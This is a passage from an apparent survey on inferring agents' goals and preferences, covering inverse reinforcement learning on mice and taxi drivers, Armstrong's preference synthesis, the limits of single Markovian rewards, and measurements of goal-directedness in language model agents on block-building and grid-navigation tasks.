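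Each driver's current goal was the destination, while the weights described preferences about the route. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that these preferences were the same for every destination, so they could learn one set of weights from all the training trips. They also pooled all the drivers, so the weights may not fit any one driver well. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used preferences learned from taxi drivers to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a route. An observer who knows that a driver avoids left turns, for instance, can learn more about the destination when the driver makes one.

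Mistakes can distort the estimates if the agent makes more of them in some places than in others. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) write in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard method assumes the agent's choices are similarly random in every state. They suggest that taxi drivers may choose more carefully in some parts of a city, depending on how much they expect to earn there. Their method learns the agent's rewards along with how random its choices are in each state. The weights in the title apply to this randomness, not to goals.

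### Weights that drift

The weights so far stay fixed, and the observer chooses the features. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, infer the features as well and let the weights change over time. They model the reward at location s and time t as

r_t(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

Each u is a *goal map*, which assigns a number to every location, and each α is that map's weight at time t. A water map, for example, might have a high number at a water port and low numbers elsewhere.

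This reduces how much there is to estimate. A separate reward for each of 25 squares at each of 50 steps would require 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights require only 150. Ashwood and colleagues also assume that each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change, so the model penalises sudden jumps. They estimate everything as follows:

1. Start with random maps and weights.
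2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the observed actions more probable, with a penalty for large values.
3. Keep the maps fixed and adjust the weights in the same way, with a penalty for jumps.
4. Repeat until the answers settle.

They choose the number of maps, and the strength of the penalties, by checking which settings best predict trajectories held back from the fitting.

Ashwood and colleagues first simulated an agent that cared more about water at the start and more about home at the end. The method accurately recovered both maps and both curves of weights from 160 trajectories. Doubling a map and halving its weights gives the same rewards, so they had to put the recovered maps and weights on the same scale as the true ones before comparing them.

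They then analysed the recordings of mice in a maze that Zhu and colleagues later studied using a model with switching intentions. They used a clustering program to select 200 similar trajectories from the mice short of water and 207 from the others. This excluded roughly the first 25 trajectories of each thirsty mouse, from when it was still learning the maze.

For the thirsty mice, the method found a map with a large reward at the water port and another with a large reward at the entrance, which was the way home. The water map's weight was high when a mouse came in, then fell as the home map's weight rose. After about six seconds, home was more rewarding than water.

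Ashwood and colleagues attribute this change to the mice having drunk enough and grown tired, but six seconds is a short time to tire. The maze branches six times between the entrance and the water, so a mouse that passed one junction a second would reach the water in about six seconds. The weight on water may have fallen simply because the mice had got there. The model's state includes where a mouse is but not whether it has drunk, so the model can represent an achieved goal only as a falling weight.

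The other mice had no access to the water port, and the method inferred about the same reward there as the average elsewhere. It again found a home map, and one that Ashwood and colleagues call "explore". The explore map gave rewards at many locations, an especially large one near the entrance, and a strong penalty at the entrance itself. Its weight was positive when the mice entered. Mice that only wanted to get away from the entrance might have produced a similar map. Curiosity should also depend on where a mouse has already been, which a fixed map can't represent.

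In both groups, the method predicted the held-back trajectories far better than two methods with fixed rewards. But the state used in those two methods also left out whether the mouse had drunk, so the comparison is good evidence that something changed during each visit but weaker evidence that the weights changed. The method also needs over a hundred trajectories, and it learns a separate reward for each location, which would be impractical in a much larger environment.

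The weights in this model differ from the probabilities in Zhu and colleagues' model, where only one intention is active at a time. When their model gives "thirsty" a probability of 0.5, the observer is unsure which single intention the mouse has. The maze makes it hard to tell which model is right, because it has no equivalent of the tearoom. No location offers both some water and some of what a mouse gets from going home, so a mouse that wants both still has to choose one. Adding a second port with less water near the entrance might help. A mouse that weighed both goals could settle for it, while a mouse with one goal at a time would have less reason to stop there.

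*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by letting an animal's rewards and choices depend on what it did recently as well as on where it is. Such a model could represent a mouse that prefers corridors it hasn't just visited.

The recurring patterns in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* can be active at the same time, so a mouse grooming its side might combine a grooming pattern with a turning pattern. The method learns these patterns from how actions change the animal's state, so nobody has to list the features in advance. The weights it fits to the animal's actions mix the reward of an action with the value of what follows, so it subtracts the later value to get weights for the rewards alone. Without this subtraction, an observer might think the walker enjoys walking west,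 when the walker is going that way to reach the library.

None of these models says why a weight changes when it does. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, give one possible rule in a design for artificial agents. In the basic version, each goal g has a desire level D(g), which the agent repeatedly updates:

D(g) ← D(g) + 1 − satisfaction of g.

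Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, so a goal's level keeps rising until the agent fully satisfies it. Suppose the walker's levels for coffee and quiet both start at 3, and she updates them once a morning. Three mornings at the café, with perfect coffee and no quiet, would leave coffee at 3 and raise quiet to 6. Rens and Moodley use the rule to control agents, not to infer goals. But an observer with reason to assume such a rule could calculate the levels from their starting values and a record of the agent's experiences, without fitting a new weight at every moment.

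### Combining a person's preferences into one function

The estimates above describe the trade-offs a person makes, but a helper might want to know which trade-offs she would endorse. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, has proposed building a utility function from more than behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the aim as making AI systems that serve people well. The AI would do most of the inferring, but people would have to supply the assumptions, the definitions, the method of learning preferences and the process for combining them.

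The basic unit is a *partial preference*, a simple judgement that A is better than B within the situation the person has in mind. The walker might picture herself tired on a Monday and think coffee would be better than tea. The judgement doesn't cover every Monday or every cup of coffee. People also have *meta-preferences*, preferences about their own preferences. The walker may wish coffee mattered less to her.

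*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises Armstrong's procedure for combining partial preferences. The procedure sorts them into levels, with ordinary preferences at the bottom, preferences about those one level up, and so on. It then combines them from the top level down, and the results at each level can change how it handles the next. This produces a utility function over entire histories of the world.

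For example, suppose her choices suggest equal weights for coffee and quiet, and her meta-preference calls for halving the weight of coffee. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights become 1/3 for coffee and 2/3 for quiet. The library is then worth 6.7, the tearoom 6 and the café 3.3, so the function ranks the library first even though she goes to the tearoom every morning. Giving priority to her actual choices would put the tearoom first. Giving priority to her meta-preferences is a value judgement, because it favours her wishes about herself over her habits.

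Putting the preferences on a common scale requires another judgement. A simple method is to score the worst outcome on each goal 0 and the best 1, then add the scores. With the original three places, the tearoom scores 1.2 and the others score 1 each. We can then add a building site that has no coffee and scores −40 for quiet.

| Place | Coffee, rescaled | Quiet, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
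| Café | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Tearoom | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Building site | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The café now comes first, although she would never go to the building site and nothing about the other places has changed. The site stretched the scale for quiet so much that the differences between the places she might visit became small. Leaving out absurd options could help, but someone would have to decide which ones are absurd.

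The preferences also need weights. A person may crave coffee intensely for ten minutes a day and mildly wish for quiet all year. Their partial preferences don't determine whether intensity or duration should count for more, unless they also have a meta-preference about that.

Armstrong speaks of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one, because people don't have a complete utility function to learn. One objection is that nobody can check the result, since even if an AI carried out the procedure perfectly, there would be no separate set of true preferences to compare with its answer. A defender can reply that if the walker saw the result and rejected it, her reaction would be a preference that the procedure should have included. But she can't inspect a utility function over entire histories of the world, and her verdict on a few examples might depend on which ones she saw first.

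*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as basic. It challenges, among other ideas, the claims that people approximately maximise a utility function and that being rational means maximising expected utility. Armstrong's proposal can survive the criticism of the first claim because it starts from partial preferences that may conflict. It is more exposed to the criticism of the second, since it combines those preferences into a single utility function. If someone can be perfectly rational without such a function, giving her one may settle questions she had good reason to leave open.

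A partial preference also depends on concepts that may not fit new situations. According to AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong was working on how an AI could extend its concepts sensibly, for example when it has learned to recognise hot dogs and then sees an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. If the walker buys headphones that block out all the café's noise, the café's score for quiet could be 10 or still 0, depending on whether she wanted silence or an empty room. An observer who knew precisely how much weight she gives to quiet still wouldn't know which score to use.

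## Preferences that fixed weights cannot express

Suppose the tearoom's scores drop from 6 for coffee and 6 for quiet to 4 for each. The café still scores 10 and 0 and the library 0 and 10, but the walker keeps going to the tearoom. The tearoom is now worth 4 to her, whatever her coffee weight w. The café's 10w and the library's 10(1 − w) add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and no value of w puts the tearoom first.

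She needn't be making a mistake. If she likes to read over a cup of coffee, she needs some of each, and she might rank places by the lower of their two scores. That score is 4 for the tearoom and 0 for both the café and the library.

On a graph with coffee on one axis and quiet on the other, the line from the café to the library passes through (5,5), above the tearoom at (4,4). Anyone who gives both goals positive weight prefers (5,5) to the tearoom. The weighted sum at any point on the line is an average of the sums at the two ends, so at least one end is worth as much as (5,5), and therefore more than the tearoom. The same argument rules out any option below the line joining two others. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs between goals.

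### What an estimator would report

Suppose she goes to the tearoom on 16 of 20 mornings and to the café and the library on two each. The maximum entropy method starts with zero weights and predicts an average of 4.7 for each goal. Her actual average is only 4.2 for each, so the method lowers both weights to about −1.04. These weights reproduce her visits exactly, but they imply that she dislikes both coffee and quiet. If a cellar opened with no coffee and no quiet, the model would predict that she goes there on more than 99% of mornings.

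If the observer forbids negative weights, the best fit is zero for both goals, so the model predicts that she chooses at random. Negative weights are more dangerous because the model fits perfectly, and the observer has no low β to indicate that something is missing.

The observer can easily fix this by using the lower of the two scores as the reward for a visit, which gives 4 for the tearoom and 0 for the other places. A single number per place can then still describe her preferences, though it isn't a sum of the two scores with fixed weights. This fix assumes that she wants some of both every morning. If she only wanted a balance over the week, she would do better to alternate between the café and the library, which would give her an average of 5 on each score.

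### Priorities, thresholds and missing rankings

A walker with a strict priority might always choose the quieter place and consider coffee only to break ties. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights of 11 for quiet and 1 for coffee reproduce this rule exactly. Finer scores require a larger weight on quiet. For her to give up 10 points of coffee for 0.1 of quiet, quiet would have to count more than 100 times as much as coffee, and for 0.01 of quiet, more than 1,000 times. An observer who saw her choose between places that differed less and less in quiet would have to keep raising the estimate of that weight. But few people's priorities are this strict. Someone who put safety strictly before coffee would never cross a road to reach a café, so a large weight on safety usually describes people better.

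With only three options, a threshold can produce a choice that no fixed weights explain. Suppose someone wants the best coffee available in any place that scores at least 5 for quiet. Given places with coffee and quiet scores of (9,4), (6,5) and (3,9), she picks (6,5). If the weights sum to 1, preferring it to (9,4) requires a coffee weight of at most 1/4, while preferring it to (3,9) requires at least 4/7. An observer who saw only one of these comparisons would find weights that fit, and would think she cared mainly about quiet if it was the first, or mainly about coffee if it was the second.

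Weights can also depend on context. Suppose the tearoom scores 6 and 6 again, and she gives coffee a weight of 0.8 after a bad night and 0.2 after a good one. She goes to the café after bad nights and to the library after good ones. No fixed weight allows both, since she would choose the café over the tearoom only if w were at least 0.6, and the library only if it were at most 0.4. An observer who knows how she slept can estimate two weights instead of one. Vamplew and colleagues give a biological example: pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Their conclusion that a single reward signal can't combine such drives seems too strong, because a reward could depend on how hungry or injured the animal is.

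An agent may have no ranking between some of its goals. Suppose the walker can't decide whether to spend an evening with a grieving friend or at her sister's concert. If she were indifferent, a slightly better seat should tip her towards the concert. If she still can't decide when offered one, she isn't indifferent and has no ranking of the two. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it always scores one option higher or both the same. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise points out that reward functions in general can encode only goals that are comparable with one another.

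One alternative is to give the agent a range of weights and count her as preferring an option only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. This range resembles an observer's uncertainty about a single weight, except that more observations would narrow the observer's uncertainty but not her range. Even when she prefers neither option, she has to spend the evening somewhere, so an observer who sees only where she goes could mistake an arbitrary choice for a preference.

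### Goals in order of priority

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, replace weights with a ranked list of goals, which may conflict. They define an agent's intentions as the highest-priority goals that are consistent with one another and with what the agent knows. To find them, one works down the list:

1. Start with every future that is possible as far as the agent knows.
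2. Keep only the futures in which the top goal comes true. If there are none, keep them all and mark the goal as inactive.
3. Do the same for each lower goal in turn, using the futures that remain.

In one example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so she intends to be rich and happy, and the PhD goal is inactive. When she goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich, the PhD goal becomes active, and happiness becomes inactive because the PhD rules it out.

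An inactive goal stays on the list and can become active again. Suppose the walker is on her way to the library when a friend calls to ask for urgent help on the other side of town. Helping goes to the top of the list, and the goal of reaching the library becomes inactive because she doesn't have time for both. If the friend then says everything is fine, she drops the goal of helping, and the library goal becomes active again without her adopting it a second time.

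This gives another explanation for her turn at (2,1). The changing-goal model treats such a turn as a random switch. On Khan and Lespérance's account, she may have ranked coffee above the library throughout, with time for only one, and changed her intention at (2,1) because she learned that the café was closed. The two explanations predict different behaviour the next morning if the café is open again, because a walker who still has these priorities will set out for coffee.

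The agent in the PhD example stops intending to be happy even though she hasn't achieved happiness, found it impossible or dropped it as a goal. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals would not disappear so easily. Khan and Lespérance describe an idealised agent that recalculates its best set of intentions after every event, which they acknowledge could waste effort. They also require the agent to rank all its goals without ties. If two goals could tie, the account wouldn't determine which to pursue when they conflicted, and an unrelated event might change the agent's intentions. So the account can't represent the walker who is unable to rank the concert and her friend.

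The account describes how intentions follow from priorities but doesn't infer either from behaviour. Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, adds a goal recogniser but treats it as a black box. In his example, a rescue drone wants to reach a destination and, as a lower priority, to pass through a certain location on the way. A controller warns it of a thunderstorm at that location, which makes the detour impossible, and asks it to visit a new location instead. Once the recogniser has identified the drone's intention to go to the new location, Khan's method can trace that intention back to the controller's request.

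### What a single reward function cannot express

The observer's repair for the run-down tearoom was a reward that wasn't a weighted sum of coffee and quiet. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that this kind of repair fails when a person's rule applies to totals over time. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the current state and action. Their theorem has these premises:

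- The agent has several such rewards, and each policy has an expected discounted total for each one.
- A rule uses those totals to rank all policies.
- The environment and the discount factor stay the same.

They prove that if any single Markovian reward gives the same ranking of policies, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

Suppose the walker ranks policies by whichever total is lower, coffee or quiet. She can always go to the café, always go to the library, or toss a fair coin each morning to choose between them. She ranks the coin first because it gives her some of both. But under any reward that depends only on where she goes, the coin's expected total reward is the average of the totals for the other two policies, so it can't be higher than both.

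Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward also can't express the goals of giving one reward's total strict priority over another's, getting as many totals as possible to reach their thresholds, or maximizing one total while keeping another at or above a minimum. The exceptions are trivial, such as a minimum that every policy meets.

The result depends on treating a task as a ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if a task were only a single policy, with one action in each state, some Markovian reward would make that policy optimal. They require the full ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. An observer also needs the full ranking to predict what the walker will do when her usual option disappears.

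Fixed weights cannot express goals that matter only in combination, even without a rule about totals. Suppose the walker left one glove at the café and the other at the library, and will pass both today. She is happy to collect both gloves or neither, but doesn't want just one. Let a and b be the rewards for collecting the café glove and the library glove, including any discount. Collecting neither must be better than collecting one, so a and b must both be negative. But then collecting both is worse than collecting one. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can separate from the rest, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. As with the woman with the letter, the remedy is to add information to the state, in this case whether the walker already has one glove.

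Skalse and Abate prove two further limits:

- *Attitudes to risk.* Someone may prefer a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. One might hope to express this by adjusting the reward so that large totals count for less. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their totals can differ only in scale and by a constant.
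- *Keeping options open.* The walker may want always to be able to get home before dark, whether or not she goes. A reward can express this on one map by penalising each place that is too far away. If a bridge closes, different places become too far away, and no single reward works for every map.

### Objectives with different time preferences

Weighted sums run into another difficulty if the agent discounts some goals faster than others. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play brings a reward of 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, and the agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weight.

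| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow she faces the same choice, so she plays again, and she ends up with the plan she ranks last. An observer who assumed one discount factor for both goals would conclude that she cared little about work.

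Pitis proves that no method of combining goals avoids this problem in general while meeting four conditions:

- Each goal's preferences, and the combined ones, obey the standard axioms for choosing between gambles.
- Today's preferences about tomorrow's choices are the same as tomorrow's.
- If every goal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
- The method works for any goals, whatever their discount factors, and every goal makes a difference.

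An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the gambling axioms and the indifference condition together require a weighted sum with the same weights in every state. But after one day, the value of future play falls by half and the value of future work by only a tenth. Today's plan therefore gives work more weight relative to play tomorrow, and the weights can stay the same only if the discount factors are equal.

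Pitis's solution drops the proof's assumption that preferences don't depend on history. After each day, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by its own discount factor. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so she keeps to her plan. The method needs only one extra number per goal. But it also binds her forever to her first day's preferences, which is hard to defend if she later changes her mind. Pitis therefore suggests a compromise that gradually reduces the influence of earlier weights.

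### The case for a single number

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. According to a reply by Vamplew and colleagues, Silver and his co-authors say that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they prefer a general method to separate methods for special cases.

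The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether all goals amount to maximising a reward depends on what we mean by goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a Markovian reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent such a preference if and only if the preference obeys five axioms.

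| Axiom | What it requires | A walker who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She ranks any two prospects or is indifferent between them. | She can't compare the concert with her friend. |
| Transitivity | Her preferences don't go round in a circle. | She prefers the café to the library, the library to the tearoom and the tearoom to the café. |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers. | She wants the most coffee she can get with an average of at least 5 for quiet. |
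| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | She puts quiet strictly before coffee. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories can shrink her preference between them but never reverse it. | She wants both gloves or neither. |

Independence is the least obvious. The walker with a minimum for average quiet prefers the canteen, which scores 5 for each goal, to the café, which has no quiet. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she goes to the library instead. With the coin toss, the café option averages 5 for both goals, while the canteen option averages 2.5 for coffee and 7.5 for quiet. Both now meet her minimum, so she prefers the café option. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

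The first four axioms guarantee a utility for each history. We can then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises that utility. Calculating this reward may require remembering everything that came before, unless the fifth axiom also holds.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish the goals people express from the behaviour that results, so human irrationality doesn't refute their theorem. But an observer sees only the behaviour. If the walker's choices break independence, she may want a minimum average of quiet, or her goals may satisfy all five axioms and she may be bad at judging gambles. Her choices alone don't determine which of them are mistakes, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

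Vamplew and colleagues reply to Silver and his co-authors that a single reward is the special case, since a method that handles several rewards can also handle one. They add that an agent that keeps its goals separate can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when their importance changes. Their objection about concave regions is less decisive because it applies only to weighted sums of a given set of goals. A reward equal to the lower of two scores is also a single number, and it selects the tearoom. But an observer still needs the separate scores to predict how she will respond to a new or altered place.

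### What a richer model costs

Skalse and Abate warn that most reward-learning methods assume a single Markovian reward, and so will often use the wrong model. With a more flexible model, the observer avoids some of these errors but learns less from each choice. Suppose the observer allows for diminishing returns by raising each score to a power p between 0 and 1 before weighting it. When p is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum, and if the agent chooses the original tearoom, the coffee weight must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, as before. When p is 0.5, the same choice shows only that the weight lies between about 0.23 and 0.77. As p approaches 0, almost any weight is consistent with the choice.

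To estimate both the coffee weight and p, the observer could lower the tearoom's two scores together until she stops going. Suppose she leaves when both scores reach 3.6. That fits a coffee weight of 0.6 with p = 0.5, but it also fits equal weights with p = 0.68. To distinguish these, the observer could close the café and repeat the test with the library as the only alternative. She would leave the tearoom at 1.6 if her coffee weight is 0.6, and at 3.6 if her weights are equal. If she sometimes chose at random, each test would take many mornings.

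Priority lists are hard to infer for a different reason. Ten goals can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and the observer learns which of two goals ranks higher only when the walker has to give one of them up.

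## Attributing goals to language model agents

Every method described so far assumes that the agent has a goal and infers what it is. That assumption is safe for a woman walking to a café, but less safe for a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. Developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation and writes an action, other software carries out the action, and the model receives a new description. Its actions may look purposeful because it has goals, or only because it learned from text written by people who had goals.

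### Whether there is a goal to infer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, a practical standard known as the *intentional stance*. We could in principle predict a chess program's moves from its code, but it is much quicker to assume that it wants to win.

A well-known objection, which the philosopher Ned Block developed for conversation, uses a lookup table. Someone writes down the next step that a person walking to get coffee would take in every situation she could meet, and a machine follows the entries. Assuming that the machine wants coffee predicts its movements perfectly, but many people would deny that it wants anything, because it only looks things up.

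For one map of 100 squares, the table needs only 100 entries, but the machine will then walk into a barrier if roadworks block its route, so it fails the counterfactual test for a goal. To cover every combination of closed squares, the table would need about 10³² entries. A machine of realistic size that copes with any roadworks must therefore be working out routes somehow. Mentalists and functionalists disagree about whether working out routes to coffee amounts to wanting it. Tests for goals in language models should use situations the models can't have memorised.

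Sometimes an observer must find the agent before inferring its goal. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) recorded a grid containing an agent that had learned to reach one edge and a decoy that moved at random. Their observing system started with the network of another agent, which had learned to collect food, and adjusted that network to predict the recording. After 35 episodes, the system imitated the edge-seeking agent far better than a random walk would, so it had distinguished that agent from the decoy. The test had only one decoy, and the two agents had much the same design.

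### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's standard into a number. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives one model of behaviour for every level of competence.
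2. Score each of these policies by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the agent actually does.
3. Take the best score and subtract the score for guessing.

In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π′(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ],

where π is the agent's policy, the maximum is over the policies π′ from step 1, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each. In a Markov decision process, every π′ is a version of the softmax policy, so finding the maximum means finding the best β.

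In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which holds cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average score of −0.50. Random guessing would score −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options.

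We can get rough figures for the walker by using the simpler softmax model from earlier and choosing the best β each time:

| Steps seen | MEG for the café | MEG for the library |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After three steps, the goal of reaching the café predicts her movements much better than guessing, but after five, neither goal predicts them much better than guessing. MEG, like the single-goal posterior, assumes one utility function for the whole walk, so it gives a low score to someone who has changed her mind.

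The library scores 0.17 after three steps, even though two of those steps took her away from it. MEG allows β to be negative, so an agent that reliably avoids something gets the same score as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

MEG also can't distinguish a means from an end. If the walker can get coffee only by being at the café, MacDermott and colleagues' theorem implies that her MEG for being at the café is at least as high as her MEG for having coffee. This helps in finding early evidence of a distant goal, since an agent working towards something next week must also appear to work towards something tomorrow. But it makes MEG less useful for predicting what the agent would do if the café ran out of coffee.

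An easy goal is hard to detect for a different reason. In one experiment, an agent crosses a small windy grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew from one square per side to four, the best policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well by accident. A neural network also searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, and MEG for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those.

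The choice of which variables to measure goals over matters even more. If U can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because U can be chosen to reward whatever the agent does, as in the example of the walker who liked going east and then liked going west. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as states of the world, and they note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. But if an observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score will be too low. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goals that a chosen set of variables provides, and say that an agent may still have goals when that evidence is lacking.

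### Separating a weak goal from weak ability

A low MEG can also mean that the agent has the goal but is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare each language model with what the same model could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

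An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as they allow.

They tested this with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so measuring repeatedly was worthwhile. To find out how well each model could measure, they also asked it to find the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that measured every block with the errors the model had made in that task and stacked the two that seemed tallest. Suppose that towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random choice and the simulated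 builder gained 2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times per task for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the text it had to process didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, which made it worse at building the tower.

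Greater ability did not always come with greater goal-directedness in other tasks either. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness in all four main tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still well below what it could have built.

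These scores measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, and that training may conflict with measuring a block 20 times. A model that measures once may therefore be weakly pursuing the goal of a tall tower, or fully pursuing a mixture of height and speed. Similarly, the walker's tearoom visits looked careless to an observer who knew only about the coffee goal. The method also assumes that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. If it tries equally little at both, the method will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

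### A useless key and a mistaken map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model much the same problem as the walker's. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can run and inspect. At each turn, the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and moved one square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open ground to mazes. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, Arghal and colleagues made ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each.

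The model made fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This is fair evidence that the goal's position guided its moves, since a model that merely tended to go right, for example, should have done worse on some of the altered grids.

In a later test, a locked door stood between the model and the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed but the now useless key remained, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

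Someone who saw only these moves might infer that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always override this association. The model might also have thought it would need the key later. A weak goal of collecting keys, a habit and a false belief would all produce detours like these, and the observer would need further experiments to tell them apart. For example, if the model stopped collecting the key when the prompt stated that it does nothing, the model had probably been acting on a false belief.

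The 75% is less striking because it describes a small number of mistakes, as about 97% of the model's moves were optimal. Even random mistakes would often have led towards the key, since half of all possible moves on open ground bring an agent closer to any given square. Another test used a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key. With about 100 pairs of runs, this difference in success could easily be due to chance.

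Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to work out from these numbers what each square of the grid contained. They call the probe's reconstruction of the grid a cognitive map. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its average error in locating the agent or the goal was under two squares, even on the largest grids.

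Of the moves that were not the best on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were the best on the map decoded from the model's activations. This share ranged from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves by an agent that was wrong about where things were. An observer with only the actions would have had to explain these moves by a low β or a different goal, just as the walker's trip to a closed café could have several explanations.

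But a wrong move can also match a wrong map by luck, especially on open ground, where two of the four possible moves are usually right. On average, the true grid correctly predicted about 87% of all moves, slightly more than the decoded maps' 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to a single best guess for the agent's position and another for the goal's. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid. This is weaker support than it seems, because each extra candidate also gives a random move another way to count as correct.

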